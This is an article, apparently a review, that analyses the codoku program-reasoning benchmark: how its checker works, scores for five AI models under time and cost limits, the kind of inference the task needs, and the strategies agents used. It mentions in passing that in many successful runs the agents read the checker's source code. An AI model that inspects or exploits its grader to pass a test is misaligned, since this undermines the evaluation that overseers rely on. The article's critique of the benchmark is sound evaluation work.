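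The checker confirms that the agent has changed nothing outside the blanks and has used the right numbers, and that the control-flow graph is correct. It then runs the program and compares its output and path with the required ones. It doesn't compare the answer with the original program, so any filling that passes is accepted, as all six solutions to the toy puzzle would be. CodeARC's checker faced the difficulty of deciding whether two programs agree on every possible input. This checker avoids that difficulty because the conditions themselves define a correct answer.

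### Five agents and 300 puzzles

The real puzzles are far larger than the toy. The team generated 100 of each size, with these averages:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | 59 | 135 | 366 |
| Lines of code | 39 | 72 | 133 |
| Possible fillings (typical) | 10⁷² | 10¹⁸² | 10⁵⁴⁰ |
| Input-output examples | 3.7 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

Five models attempted every puzzle inside a coding agent called Pi, with high reasoning effort. They could use any standard tool, including SMT solvers, and could submit as many attempts to the checker as they liked within the limits. Each run had at most one hour, $15 of model use and 128 requests to the model. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

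| Model | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77 | 62 | 50 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67 | 53 | 54 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 29 | 22 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 28 | 11 | 29 |
| GLM 5.3 | 50 | 22 | 12 | 28 |

The bottom three are open-weight models. GLM 5.3, a later version of the model that got full marks on CRUXEval, failed half of even the small puzzles.

Of the 876 unsuccessful runs, 815 ended without a completed program for the checker to test, and 784 reached one of the limits, nearly always the one-hour time limit. The scores therefore depend partly on speed. Kimi K3 typically took 53 minutes on the large puzzles it solved, compared with 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a longer time limit might have helped it considerably.

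The limits may also have determined which model came first on large puzzles. Claude Opus 5 reached its spending limit on 24 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on none, and their scores differed by only four puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost an average of 32 cents per large puzzle, against $7.20 for Claude Opus 5, so a comparison at equal cost would also give different results.

The team retested GPT-5.6 Sol on large puzzles with all three limits doubled, and it solved 8 more. In a separate test with more reasoning effort, it solved 11 more. The team gives both figures out of 54, but that is the number of puzzles the model had already solved, and it had left 46 unsolved. These gains suggest that time wasn't the only obstacle for this model, at least up to two hours.

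### Which form of inference a codoku needs

In a codoku, the input and output are known and part of the program is missing. This corresponds to induction in Peirce's bean scheme. But nobody tests the finished program on held-out inputs, so a solution that works only for the given examples counts as correct, and the agent doesn't have to generalise.

The task is much closer to input prediction, except that the unknown is in the program instead of the input. The agent looks for a way to fill the gap in the program that would account for the required output and path, and any that does is accepted. The task is therefore abduction in the same limited sense as input prediction.

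Much of the work is deduction, though. In the toy puzzle, every step from c = 0 to the two possible conditions follows necessarily from the requirements, and the only choices left make no difference. In a large puzzle, an agent can't follow every consequence this way. It has to suppose a value for a blank, work out what the program would then do, and revise the value if the result conflicts with a condition several loop iterations later. A codoku score can't separate the agent's skill at making suppositions from its skill at tracing their consequences.

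### Is the reasoning unavoidable?

The team claims that codoku puzzles "make program reasoning unavoidable" even for agents with tools. A program with blanks can't run, so there is no behaviour to observe, and no computer could try 10⁷² fillings. (It could try the toy puzzle's 16,200 in seconds.)

This rules out only the crudest shortcuts. Once an agent has filled in all the blanks, the program runs, and the checker reports the first condition the program breaks. Every successful run in the study executed at least one candidate program, and the median was five. An agent could in principle make progress by repeatedly changing whatever the checker flagged, with little understanding of the whole.

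The team looked for signs of particular strategies in the successful runs. The shares varied by model and puzzle size:

| Strategy | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|
| Working out values by algebra | 14–67% |
| Repairing a candidate after a failed check | 3–55% |
| Using an SMT solver | Up to 15% |
| Filling all the blanks in one attempt | Up to 5% |

A run could show several strategies, and in many runs the agent also read the checker's source code or wrote a script to search through fillings. The team identified the strategies by keywords, so these figures would omit any reasoning that contained none of them. Still, agents seem to have narrowed the possibilities before searching, which supports the team's claim better than the size of the search space does.

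In the study's longest example, Claude Opus 5 took 36 minutes to solve a small puzzle that the other four models failed to solve within the hour. The puzzle's function ends by combining its variables into a checksum, a single number that changes if any of them changes. Claude worked backwards from the required checksums to find what the variables had to be. It also simplified part of the calculation by filling one expression with `pa2 - pa2`, which is always 0.

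But it also wrote a script that tried 96 million random fillings without success. It then checked its algebra, found too few distinct values in its samples, restricted the operators and got a match. This search and the algebra behind it took about 26 of the 36 minutes. Much of that effort went into factoring large numbers and doing arithmetic with remainders, which programmers seldom need to do in order to understand a function. So failing such a puzzle is poor evidence that a model can't reason about ordinary code.

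When an agent uses a solver, it is also unclear whether the score measures the agent's reasoning or the solver's. The agent must understand what each statement does to translate the program into conditions correctly. The solver then finds the values that satisfy them. If somebody wrote a general tool that translated any codoku into conditions for a solver, an agent could call that tool just as it now calls Python to answer a CRUXEval question.

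It is an open question whether such a tool would work on puzzles of this size. The team's generator already uses an SMT solver, but only to find missing values once the variables and operators are in place. Running a solver alone on all 300 puzzles would be a good test of the claim. So would running the same five models without tools, which would show how much of their success came from the search scripts and solvers.
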